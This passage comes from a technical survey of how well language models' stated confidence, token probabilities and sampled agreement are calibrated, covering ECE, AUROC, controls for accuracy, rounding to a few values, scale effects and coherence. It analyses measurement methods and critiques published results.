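| GPT-OSS-20B with low and high effort, LiveBench, P(True) | 59.5, 89.5 | 22.2, 6.2 | 16.0 | −1.1 | 8.9 |

The Qwen2.5 models are much like the two invented models that always gave a confidence of 0.9. For each Qwen2.5 model, accuracy and ECE add up to about 94%, roughly its mean stated confidence. The larger model was right much more often but about equally confident, and almost all of its calibration advantage disappears in the controlled comparisons.

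Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, kept more than half of its advantage over the 8B model, so accuracy can't fully explain that advantage. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B went from a clear advantage to a slight disadvantage. For GPT-OSS-20B, the two controls give conflicting results on whether high effort improved calibration.

The same pattern appeared on tasks with partial credit, such as programs that pass some of their tests. On two such datasets, Qwen2.5 72B had a lower raw ECE than the 7B model, by 5.8 and 8.0 points, but a higher ECE in both the distribution-aligned and instance-aligned comparisons.

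The paper concludes that higher accuracy accounts for part of the reported advantage of larger and reasoning models, not that these models are poorly calibrated.

The exact number of reversals is uncertain because some of the published figures can't be right. A model's instance-aligned score depends on which model it is paired with, yet on all five datasets, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort has identical scores whether it is paired with its own low-effort version or with GPT-OSS-120B. On LiveBench, Llama 3.1 70B also has the same raw ECE and Brier score for stated confidence as for P(True), which is very unlikely. These errors don't affect the basic argument, which follows from the arithmetic.

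### How controlling for accuracy can mislead

The distribution-aligned comparison can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model always gives a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0. If a researcher reweights its answers so that its accuracy is 50%, its confidence is still 0.8 and its ECE rises to 0.3.

The weights distort calibration because they depend on whether an answer was correct, which is what the confidence is meant to predict. In this example, a wrong answer gets four times the weight of a correct one, so the odds of being correct fall to a quarter at every confidence level. At confidence 0.8, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and the weighted accuracy is 0.5. At confidence 0.95, they fall from 19:1 to 19:4, and the weighted accuracy is 0.83. Only confidences of exactly 0 or 1 would still match the weighted accuracy.

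Reweighting results to give two models the same accuracy can reverse a correct ranking. For example, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0, while one that always gives 0.7 and is right 50% of the time has an ECE of 0.2. If the first model is reweighted to 50% accuracy, its ECE rises to 0.3, so the miscalibrated model appears better. If the second is instead reweighted to 80%, its ECE falls to 0.1 and the calibrated model still ranks first, so the ranking depends on the accuracy chosen for the comparison.

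Instance alignment also selects questions by their outcomes, and it can penalize the less accurate model. Suppose one model always gives a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while another always gives 0.5 and is right 50% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 questions both are right on 40 and both are wrong on 10. Both models' accuracy on these 50 questions is 80%, so the first has an ECE of 0 and the second an ECE of 0.3.

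*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* states that its reweighting assumes the distributions of confidence among correct answers and among wrong answers each stay comparable as accuracy changes. This is plausible for a model that is about 94% confident whatever the question, but not for one that lowers its confidence on harder questions, as a calibrated model should. For example, a calibrated model that was 80% confident on easier questions would be 50% confident on questions it got right half the time, but reweighting keeps its confidence at 80%.

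A reversal therefore shows that a model's lower raw error depended on its accuracy, not that the other model is better calibrated.

### The question behind each comparison

Raw calibration error is the right measure for a user who wants to know whether to take a model's confidence literally. The user expects 10 mistakes in 100 answers given at confidence 0.9. One of the two invented models makes 50 and the other makes 20. The second model's confidences are less misleading, even though the difference comes entirely from its higher accuracy.

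This benefit would disappear on harder questions unless the second model lowered its confidence there.

Other questions require other comparisons:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| How far are a model's confidences from its accuracy on questions like these? | Raw ECE |
| Would its lower error remain if it made more mistakes but kept the same confidences on correct and wrong answers? | Distribution-aligned ECE |
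| Which model is more confident when both are wrong? | Mean confidence on shared errors |
| Which model gives better-calibrated ratings to the same set of answers? | Candidate-aligned ECE |
| Which model's confidence better separates its own correct answers from its wrong ones? | AUROC |

AUROC compares a model's confidence in its correct answers with its confidence in its wrong ones, so changing only the proportion of correct answers doesn't change it. Accuracy alone therefore can't explain the earlier finding that larger Qwen3 models had higher AUROC as well as lower ECE. AUROC can still depend on the questions, because some mistakes are easier to recognize than others.

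In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about cultural knowledge in 11 language groups. They reported ECEs of 56.8% for Doubao-2.0-lite, 58.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2% for Qwen3-Next, and described these models' consistently high confidence as "language arrogance". Most models were clearly overconfident, since they were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence.

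Qwen3-Next had the highest ECE of the three models, but this is not evidence of greater "arrogance", because it was also the least accurate. Its accuracy was 24.9%, compared with 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the two models had the same mean confidence, this difference in accuracy would produce a 14-point difference in ECE, and the actual difference was 9 points.

Accuracy does not explain every difference in the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had a lower ECE than Gemini 3.1 Pro (34.1% against 39.1%) although it was much less accurate in the main test (44.5% against 67.9%). These comparisons are only approximate, because the ECEs probably come from a different set of answers than the accuracies. A model that is right 67.9% of the time and overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above 32.1%, but Gemini's was 39.1%.

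### The Brier score and RMS calibration error in *Safetywashing*

The earlier paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that RMS calibration error was only weakly related to accuracy, which seems to contradict these results. The paper examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. If they don't, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

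For most benchmarks, the paper calculates the correlation between models' scores and a general capability score. For calibration, it uses accuracy on the same dataset instead of the general capability score. The table shows the results for chat models on MMLU (academic exams), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MedQA (medical exams). A positive correlation means that more accurate models tended to have better calibration scores.

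| Metric | MMLU | PIQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.992 | 0.834 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.201 | 0.479 | 0.386 |
| RMS calibration error after temperature scaling | −0.082 | −0.070 | 0.310 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that the Brier score mostly reflects accuracy when it is used to compare models, and recommended RMS calibration error instead. The Brier result is unsurprising, given the score's uncertainty term. The results for RMS calibration error vary more than the conclusion implies, because they counted correlations below 0.40 as low and the correlation for PIQA is above that threshold.

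The two studies probably disagree mainly because they measured confidence differently. Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that open models assigned to multiple-choice options. A model with no preference among four options gives each a probability of 0.25, so confidence measured this way tends to be low where accuracy is low. Stated confidence has no such link to accuracy. Both Qwen2.5 models stated about 94% confidence on MMLU-Pro, although one was right 49% of the time and the other 72%.

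Two models of different accuracy can have the same calibration error if each model's confidence stays close to its accuracy. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.45, while a strong one is right 80% of the time and always gives 0.85. Both have an ECE and an RMS calibration error of 0.05. The strong model still has the better (lower) Brier score, at 0.163 compared with 0.243.

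The correlation also depends on which models are compared. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* compared models within the same family, so accuracy was one of the main differences between them. Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models from many families, whose training differed in ways that can affect calibration independently of accuracy. Such differences weaken the overall correlation.

RMS calibration error is therefore better than the Brier score for comparing models of different accuracy, but it still depends on accuracy for some kinds of confidence. Humanity's Last Exam is a useful check on this because it computes RMS calibration error from models' stated confidence.

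### The falling calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Calibration errors on HLE were all above 80% at its launch in January 2025, and have fallen considerably as models have become more accurate. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the leaderboard a year later with 38.3% accuracy. In late November 2026, the leading model on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. That month, Anthropic reported 74.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

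The leaderboard gives accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. The correlation between the two is −0.83, much stronger than the correlations Ren and colleagues found for the same metric with token confidence. On average, calibration error falls by 1.02 points for each additional percentage point of accuracy. If every model had the same mean confidence and were heavily overconfident, the expected drop would be about 1 point.

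The next table groups the models by accuracy. All figures except the number of models are percentages. The last column shows the calibration error each group would have if it differed from the least accurate group only in accuracy. This equals the least accurate group's error (79.9%) minus the gain in accuracy over that group.

| Accuracy | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Expected from accuracy alone |
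|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3 | 79.9 | – |
| 10% to 20% | 13 | 15.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 |
| 20% to 30% | 7 | 24.0 | 54.0 | 62.1 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2 | 44.5 | 45.0 |

The mean error was 35 points lower in the most accurate group than in the least accurate group, and higher accuracy alone would have produced the whole difference. The two middle groups had lower errors than accuracy alone would predict, partly because they include models such as o3, whose stated confidence was unusually low.

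This calculation assumes that models are equally confident in their correct and wrong answers. If confidence were 10 points higher on correct answers, accuracy alone would account for about 31 of the 35 points. The calculation also treats calibration error as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. This is a good approximation for very overconfident models. For example, o1's accuracy and calibration error add up to 91%, close to its mean confidence of 93%. The approximation is less reliable when the difference is small, because RMS calibration error also rises when the gaps vary between bins. The most accurate models may therefore be somewhat less confident than the table suggests.

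The averages also hide large differences between individual models. From o1 to GPT-5, the error fell by 33 points, from 83% to 50%, while accuracy rose by only 17 points, so about half of the improvement came from lower stated confidence. From o1 to the leading model of November 2026, the error fell by 44 points and accuracy rose by 47, so higher accuracy alone could explain the whole improvement. Random confidences would have given the leading model an error of about 29%, lower than its actual 39%.

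Comparisons of calibration scores are clearest between equally accurate models, because they require no adjustment. The second and third models on the leaderboard had accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%, a difference that accuracy can't explain. The second model's mean confidence was at most about 67%, given its error of 20%. If the third model was overconfident by a similar amount in every bin, its mean confidence was about 97%.

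## What do the confidence numbers that a model states represent?

A stated confidence is generated text, like the answer itself, so it does not have to match any probability inside the model. A model that writes "95%" might have given "95" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.3. These are the probabilities of writing each number, not the probability that the answer is correct.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use the probabilities of the digits to get a more detailed number:

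confidence in percent = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

The average for each digit position weights the possible digits by their probabilities. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the averages are 8.7 and 4. The result is 87 + 4 = 91, although the most likely text is "95".

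*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looks inside models to test whether they compute their confidence only when prompted for it, or compute it while answering and retrieve it later. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the experiments supported the second hypothesis, and that the stored signal explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

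*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) predicted a model's stated confidence and token confidence from its internal activations. The activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token confidence, and the two predictions were largely independent. But the same activations separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

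Stated confidence may reflect how likely a model is to keep its answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still helped predict whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer, but it was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct.

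### A few round numbers

Models use only a few of the available confidence values. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 movie review excerpts from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and it stated exactly 95 for more than half of its answers. Across four classification datasets, its five most common values covered 92% of its answers on average. The corresponding figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 96%.

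In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found the same pattern in six newer models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

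Rounding alone doesn't make a model miscalibrated, since answers given at 95% could be right 95% of the time. But it leaves fewer useful thresholds for accepting answers, because all the answers at 95% pass or fail together. Averaging over the digits increased the number of distinct values on SST-2 from 8 to 630. But across the four datasets, it barely changed the ECE (0.235 to 0.234) and raised the AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670.

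### Interpolation in accuracy-rejection curves

Having so few values can also distort evaluations of confidence. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of answers rejected, with the least confident rejected first. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUARC), where higher is better.

Each distinct confidence value adds only one point to the curve, so the area under it depends on how the researcher fills the gaps between points. Linear interpolation joins neighboring points with a straight line, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next point.

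Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 70% of the time. The curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected has only two points. Accuracy is 0.70 when the user rejects nothing and, by convention, 1 when the user rejects everything. Linear interpolation between them gives an area of (0.70 + 1) / 2 = 0.85. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.70, which is the accuracy a user would get by rejecting answers at random. Linear interpolation therefore gives the model a higher score even though its identical confidence numbers can't help a user choose which answers to reject.

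Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated both areas for five methods with Qwen3-32B. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Method | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Answers at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement, four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence for the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
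| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Sampled agreement falls from first place to last. With four samples it can take at most four values, so much of its area under linear interpolation comes from the straight lines drawn between points. Random confidences scored 0.652, which should be close to the model's accuracy, so giving every answer the same confidence would have scored about 0.83 under linear interpolation and probably beaten all five methods.

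Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, which corrects this problem but can slightly understate performance. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of the answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, and rejecting 39.7%, at the next available threshold, left 98.7%. A user who needs 98% accuracy must reject 39.7% of the answers if those with equal confidence are all kept or all rejected. If the user instead rejected a random part of the tied answers, accuracy would reach 98% on average with about 26% of all answers rejected.

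### The response scale

After a small prompt change, o3 stopped stating confidences between 0% and 50% on GSM8K, which suggests that a prompt's wording can affect the confidence a model states. Most benchmarks ask for confidence with a single prompt, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the wording doesn't matter.

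Dai and Wang tested the effect of the confidence scale. They asked the model for an integer between two limits, told it that the lower limit meant no confidence and the upper limit meant absolute certainty, and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1. They kept the rest of the prompt the same.

When the lower limit of the scale rose from 0 to 60, the models kept writing numbers near the top. A model that used the scale correctly would have spread its confidences over the new range, writing 80 for a confidence of 0.5, for example. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's numbers covered 3.1% of the available range. In all six models, confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than it did with the original lower limit.

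Unusual limits did not remove the preference for round numbers either. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's confidences were multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 possible values are. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's confidences were clearly outside the range. Dai and Wang attribute these patterns to how often particular numbers appear in the training text. They found that two open models put more than 90% of their probability on multiples of five when writing a confidence from 0 to 100. This shows that the preference is present in the token probabilities, but it does not show that the training text caused it.

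A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best results. Compared with the usual scale from 0 to 100, it lowered the ECE of all six models by 0.02 to 0.04, while their accuracy stayed about the same. It also improved a psychology measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty.

These gains are small, and they need replication because some published figures contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 78% overall and 79% on the answers it gave with a confidence of 100, so about 65% of its wrong answers must also have had a confidence of 100. No correct answer can rank above those wrong answers, which limits its AUROC to about 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79.

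The clustering also makes the ECE depend more on how the bins are chosen. For the same GPT-5.2 answers on MMLU, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. On the scale from 0 to 20, the two figures are 0.054 and 0.048.

### Default confidence levels

Some models state nearly the same confidence regardless of their accuracy. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, under 19 conditions, most of them with degraded images. Its mean stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, including 0.87 in a low-light condition where only 22% of its answers were right. A confidence score taken from inside the same model detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. Each condition had only about 100 questions, but the contrast is large.

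In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) define a model's "confidence prior" as the distribution of confidences it states before any calibration training. They had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answer each of a set of mathematics problems ten times. For all three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even most wrong answers had high confidence.

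The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model's stated confidence had moved between a few high values, and the model had not learned to give lower confidence to its wrong answers. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, an easier set of mathematics problems, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

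Wang and colleagues explain this by how reinforcement learning works. The model learns only from the responses it samples, so a confidence that it almost never writes receives almost no reward. In their analysis, the strength of the push toward a confidence value is:

(probability of writing the value) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model writes 0.95 as its confidence 99% of the time and 0.30 the other 1%. Writing 0.30 gives a much better expected Brier score, but when the model is trained on that score, the gradient on the log-odds of writing 0.30 is only 0.004. If the model already wrote 0.30 half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large.

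To remedy this, they fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning. The target for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, its correct answers get a target of 0.85 and its wrong ones 0.35. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

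### Confidence in the model's own answers

The number also depends on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers presented each of the four options both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message, and each time asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

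Six open models stated confidence that was 0.18 higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.354 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, it was 0.112. When the models chose from verbal labels between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the average difference for the open models was 0.27. The two prompts differed slightly in wording ("your answer" and "the answer"), which may have contributed to these differences.

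Presenting answers as the user's also lowered the ECE, by 0.18 on average for stated percentages. This doesn't show that the models became better at judging answers. Three of the four options are always wrong, so overconfident models can lower their ECE just by stating lower numbers for everything.

### Consistency with the rules of probability

If stated confidences were probabilities, those for the four options of a question would add up to 100%, because exactly one option is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. Across these methods, the average totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

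Betting according to probabilities that add up to more than 1 across mutually exclusive options can guarantee a loss. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of four options, only one of which is correct, and is willing to pay $0.70 for a bet that returns $1 if that option is correct. Buying all four bets costs $2.80 and returns $1 whichever option is correct. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and they call probabilities coherent if they don't allow one.

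CoherenceBench, the set of tests in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, checks several such rules. One concerns questions that require two steps, such as "Where was the developer of the Suez Canal born?" The easier version, "Where was Ferdinand de Lesseps born?", supplies the answer to the first step. Anyone who can answer the two-step question correctly should be able to answer the easier one, so confidence in the two-step question should not be higher.

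A Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters broke this rule on 31% of the questions. This figure is based on agreement among 16 sampled responses, not on stated confidence. Some of the violations may be due to chance, since two questions with the same true agreement rate will often differ slightly in 16 samples.

Stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of the questions, mainly because it was nearly always close to 1 for both versions. These high values also made it fail another test. When the model gave different answers to the same factual question, its confidences in those answers should have added up to 1. The total was off by 5.06 on average, which is about what would happen if the model gave six different answers and stated a confidence close to 1 for each.

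Changes that lower calibration error don't reliably remove these violations. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its RMS calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. The average discrepancy between its confidence in two-step questions and its confidence in the separate steps also fell, from 0.244 to 0.144. But its sensitivity to rewording hardly changed (0.498 to 0.488). A version of Llama 3.1 70B with additional training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original, but its discrepancy on two-step questions was 15% larger.

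Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model directly on coherence in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* by penalizing confidences that would allow a Dutch book. This improved coherence more than fine-tuning on the Brier score did. But coherence alone does not make confidence informative, since a model that gave 25% to every option of every four-option question would be perfectly coherent.

### Rewordings and different answers

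A useful confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes and should usually change when the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods on 11 models with four sets of factual questions. They measured three properties:

- *Robustness* is how little confidence varies when the instructions are reworded, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question".
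- *Stability* is how little it varies between answers that mean the same thing.
- *Sensitivity* is how much more it varies between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

On SciQ and PopQA, the two question sets in the main results, stated confidence scored 0.98 to 1.00 on robustness and stability, but only 0.03 and 0.07 on sensitivity. The model's confidence therefore changed by only a few percentage points more between substantially different answers to the same question than between equivalent ones. P(True) was more sensitive, at 0.18 and 0.25.

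High robustness is weak evidence of quality, since a constant confidence would also be perfectly robust and stable. The rewordings were mild and did not change the response scale, so the result is compatible with Dai and Wang's finding that the scale has large effects. Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, because two different wrong answers can both warrant low confidence. On PopQA, however, stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.61.

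Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA. It could do this by reflecting how hard the question was, without assessing the particular answer. Xia and colleagues simulated confidence scores that depended only on question difficulty, and these had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0.

### Uses and training of stated confidence

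Despite these problems, stated confidence is sometimes the most practical option. Many commercial models don't give users token probabilities, and measuring agreement between samples requires running the model several times. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, asking for a confidence cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the answer alone, while four samples cost four times as much. Stated confidence is also the number people see in a conversation, so its errors can mislead them.

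Training can make a model's stated confidence much more informative. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering, with a separate reward for each. The table shows the second confidence for their seven-billion-parameter model, which they trained only on mathematics.

| Questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
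|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.780 | 0.208, 0.028 | 0.644, 0.806 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.630 | 0.276, 0.082 | 0.763, 0.809 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 0.382 | 0.419, 0.093 | 0.584, 0.585 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.050 | 0.720, 0.296 | 0.592, 0.669 |

The mathematics results may be slightly inflated, because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose which version of the trained model to report. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the model's stated confidence became better calibrated and more useful for identifying errors. On GPQA, the ECE fell by more than three quarters but the AUROC did not improve, so the model had learned to state lower numbers without getting better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

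## How do the prompt and the grading change which kind of confidence looks better?

Published comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence, token confidence or sampled agreement works best. This is partly because the studies used different prompts and grading rules, and these can change which kind of confidence looks better even when the model and its answers stay the same.

### Three conflicting comparisons

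Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chatbots' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that agreement among samples beat stated confidence. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, favored token confidence. The three studies measured different things:

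| Study | Stated confidence | Alternative | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | A probability or a phrase such as "likely" | Agreement among ten samples | ECE |
| Xiong and colleagues | A percentage | Agreement among five samples | ECE and AUROC |
| Ni and colleagues | The word "certain" or "uncertain" | Token confidence, split at a cutoff | Share of answers whose confidence matched their correctness |

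Tian and colleagues called their alternative the model's "conditional probabilities", but they estimated these from samples, so they compared the same two kinds of confidence as Xiong and colleagues. The two papers reached opposite conclusions.

The prompt explains part of this conflict, because it can make stated confidence look much better or much worse calibrated than sampled agreement. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT on SciQ, a set of science questions, and measured an ECE of 0.256 for agreement. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.065 when the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, 0.234 when it gave one guess with a probability, and 0.340 when it gave its guess first and the probability in a later reply. The model also mattered. On the same questions, Claude 1's stated confidence for a single guess was worse calibrated than its agreement (0.265 against 0.216).

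Xiong and colleagues averaged results for GPT-3.5 over five datasets. Agreement had an ECE of 0.187, compared with 0.250 for stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning. But when the prompt asked for several guesses, stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than agreement, at 0.178. Agreement had a higher AUROC (0.730) than stated confidence with either prompt (0.652 for several guesses and 0.564 for step-by-step reasoning).

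Ni and colleagues' measure favored token confidence. They chose the cutoff between "certain" and "uncertain" that gave the best results on a fifth of the questions, then tested it on the rest. They made no such adjustment for the confidence that models expressed in words. The table shows the share of answers whose confidence matched their correctness on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches. The last column shows the score a model would get by always saying "uncertain", which equals its share of wrong answers.

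| Model | Accuracy | Stated | Token | Always "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.725 | 0.704 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.299 | 0.626 | 0.719 | 0.702 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.402 | 0.518 | 0.655 | 0.598 |
| ChatGPT | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.674 | 0.577 |

For Llama 2, token confidence beat the confidence expressed in words by 27 percentage points, but it beat labeling every answer "uncertain" by only 2. The cutoff put 88% of Llama 2's answers in the "uncertain" group, so most of the 27-point advantage came from labeling most answers "uncertain" when the model was usually wrong. For ChatGPT, token confidence beat labeling every answer "uncertain" by 10 points, which is better evidence that it helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

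Measured against the same baseline, ChatGPT's token confidence did more good on common questions than on uncommon ones, although Ni and colleagues report that models judge their knowledge better on less common questions. Token confidence matched correctness for 77% of questions about celebrities' parents and 88% of the harder, less common questions that ask for a parent's child. But ChatGPT answered only 58% of the parent questions and 13% of the child questions correctly, so giving every answer the same confidence would have matched correctness for up to 58% and 87%. Token confidence improved on that baseline by 19 points for the parent questions and 1 point for the child questions.

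### The same answers in different contexts

In all three studies, the compared confidences could belong to different answers, or the studies converted them to certainty in different ways. Kim and Kang avoided this by fixing each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label, and changing only the text before the answer when they measured its token confidence. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, for a total of 20 model-dataset combinations.

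They measured the token confidence of each answer in three contexts:

- In the *bare context*, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the reply starts with the answer.
- In the *Answer slot*, the prompt contains only the question, and the reply starts with "Answer:".
- In the *Guess slot*, the prompt asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct, and the reply starts with "Guess:". The models originally produced their answers in this context.

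The table shows averages over the 20 combinations. Stated confidence stays the same because only the token measurement changes.

| | Bare context | Answer slot | Guess slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token confidence | 0.149 | 0.185 | 0.732 |
| ECE of token confidence | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |
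| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of token confidence barely differs between the bare context and the Guess slot because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel. Token confidence was mostly too low in the bare context, where its mean was 0.149, and too high in the Guess slot, where its mean was 0.732. With these means, a model that is right 60% of the time would be off by about 0.45 in the bare context and 0.13 in the Guess slot. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the gaps would be about 0.15 and 0.43. Accordingly, token confidence was better calibrated in the Guess slot in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%.

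Kim and Kang measured the effect on the comparison by subtracting the ECE of token confidence from the ECE of stated confidence. In the bare context, the average size of this difference was 0.304. Moving to the Guess slot changed the difference by almost as much, 0.287 on average. The better-calibrated kind of confidence changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. In all 8, the 95% intervals clearly supported one kind in the bare context and the other in the Guess slot.

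### Why the AUROC also changed

In all 20 combinations, token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the Guess slot than in the bare context, giving a higher AUROC. A rise in token confidence that kept the answers in the same order would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the context must have raised confidence in some answers more than in others.

A likely reason is that phrasing affects token confidence. Suppose a model knows when the Suez Canal opened but usually answers a plain question in a full sentence. The probability that its reply starts with "1869" might then be only 0.05. On another question, the model might name the wrong planet but tend to reply in one word, with a probability of 0.30, so the wrong answer ranks higher. If the prompt asks for a short guess, the probabilities might rise to 0.90 for the right answer and 0.60 for the wrong one, so the right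 answer ranks higher. These figures are invented, but the experiments fit this explanation.

When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with an instruction to give only a short guess, the AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.549 to 0.722. Moving the word "Answer:" from the prompt to the reply had little effect, and neither did adding the request for a probability have much. The prompt mattered much less for multiple-choice questions, where both prompts asked for a single letter and the phrasing could hardly vary. Changing the prompt there shifted the AUROC difference between stated and token confidence by 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 in the main experiment, and never changed which kind of confidence did better.

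Token confidence is also higher for answers that the model produced in the same context. Kim and Kang compared these answers with others that the same models gave to a prompt without a request for confidence. In the Guess slot, token confidence averaged 0.187 higher for the answers produced there. In the bare context, the two sets differed by only 0.008. A cutoff that works for a model's own answers may therefore reject too many answers from elsewhere.

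The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. In versions of the five models without instruction training, the effect on ECE was about half as large, and the effect on AUROC no longer had a consistent direction. The study covers only short English answers from open models. It shows that there is no neutral context for measuring token confidence, so a comparison needs to specify the whole prompt, which is an item in the study's reporting checklist.

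### Confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang also tested whether stated confidence responds to the content of an answer. They inserted an answer after "Guess:" and had the model generate only the probability. Stated confidence was on average 0.056 higher for the reference answer than for a plausible wrong answer that another model had generated for the same question. It was higher for the reference answer in 32% of pairs, equal in 46%, and lower in 22%.

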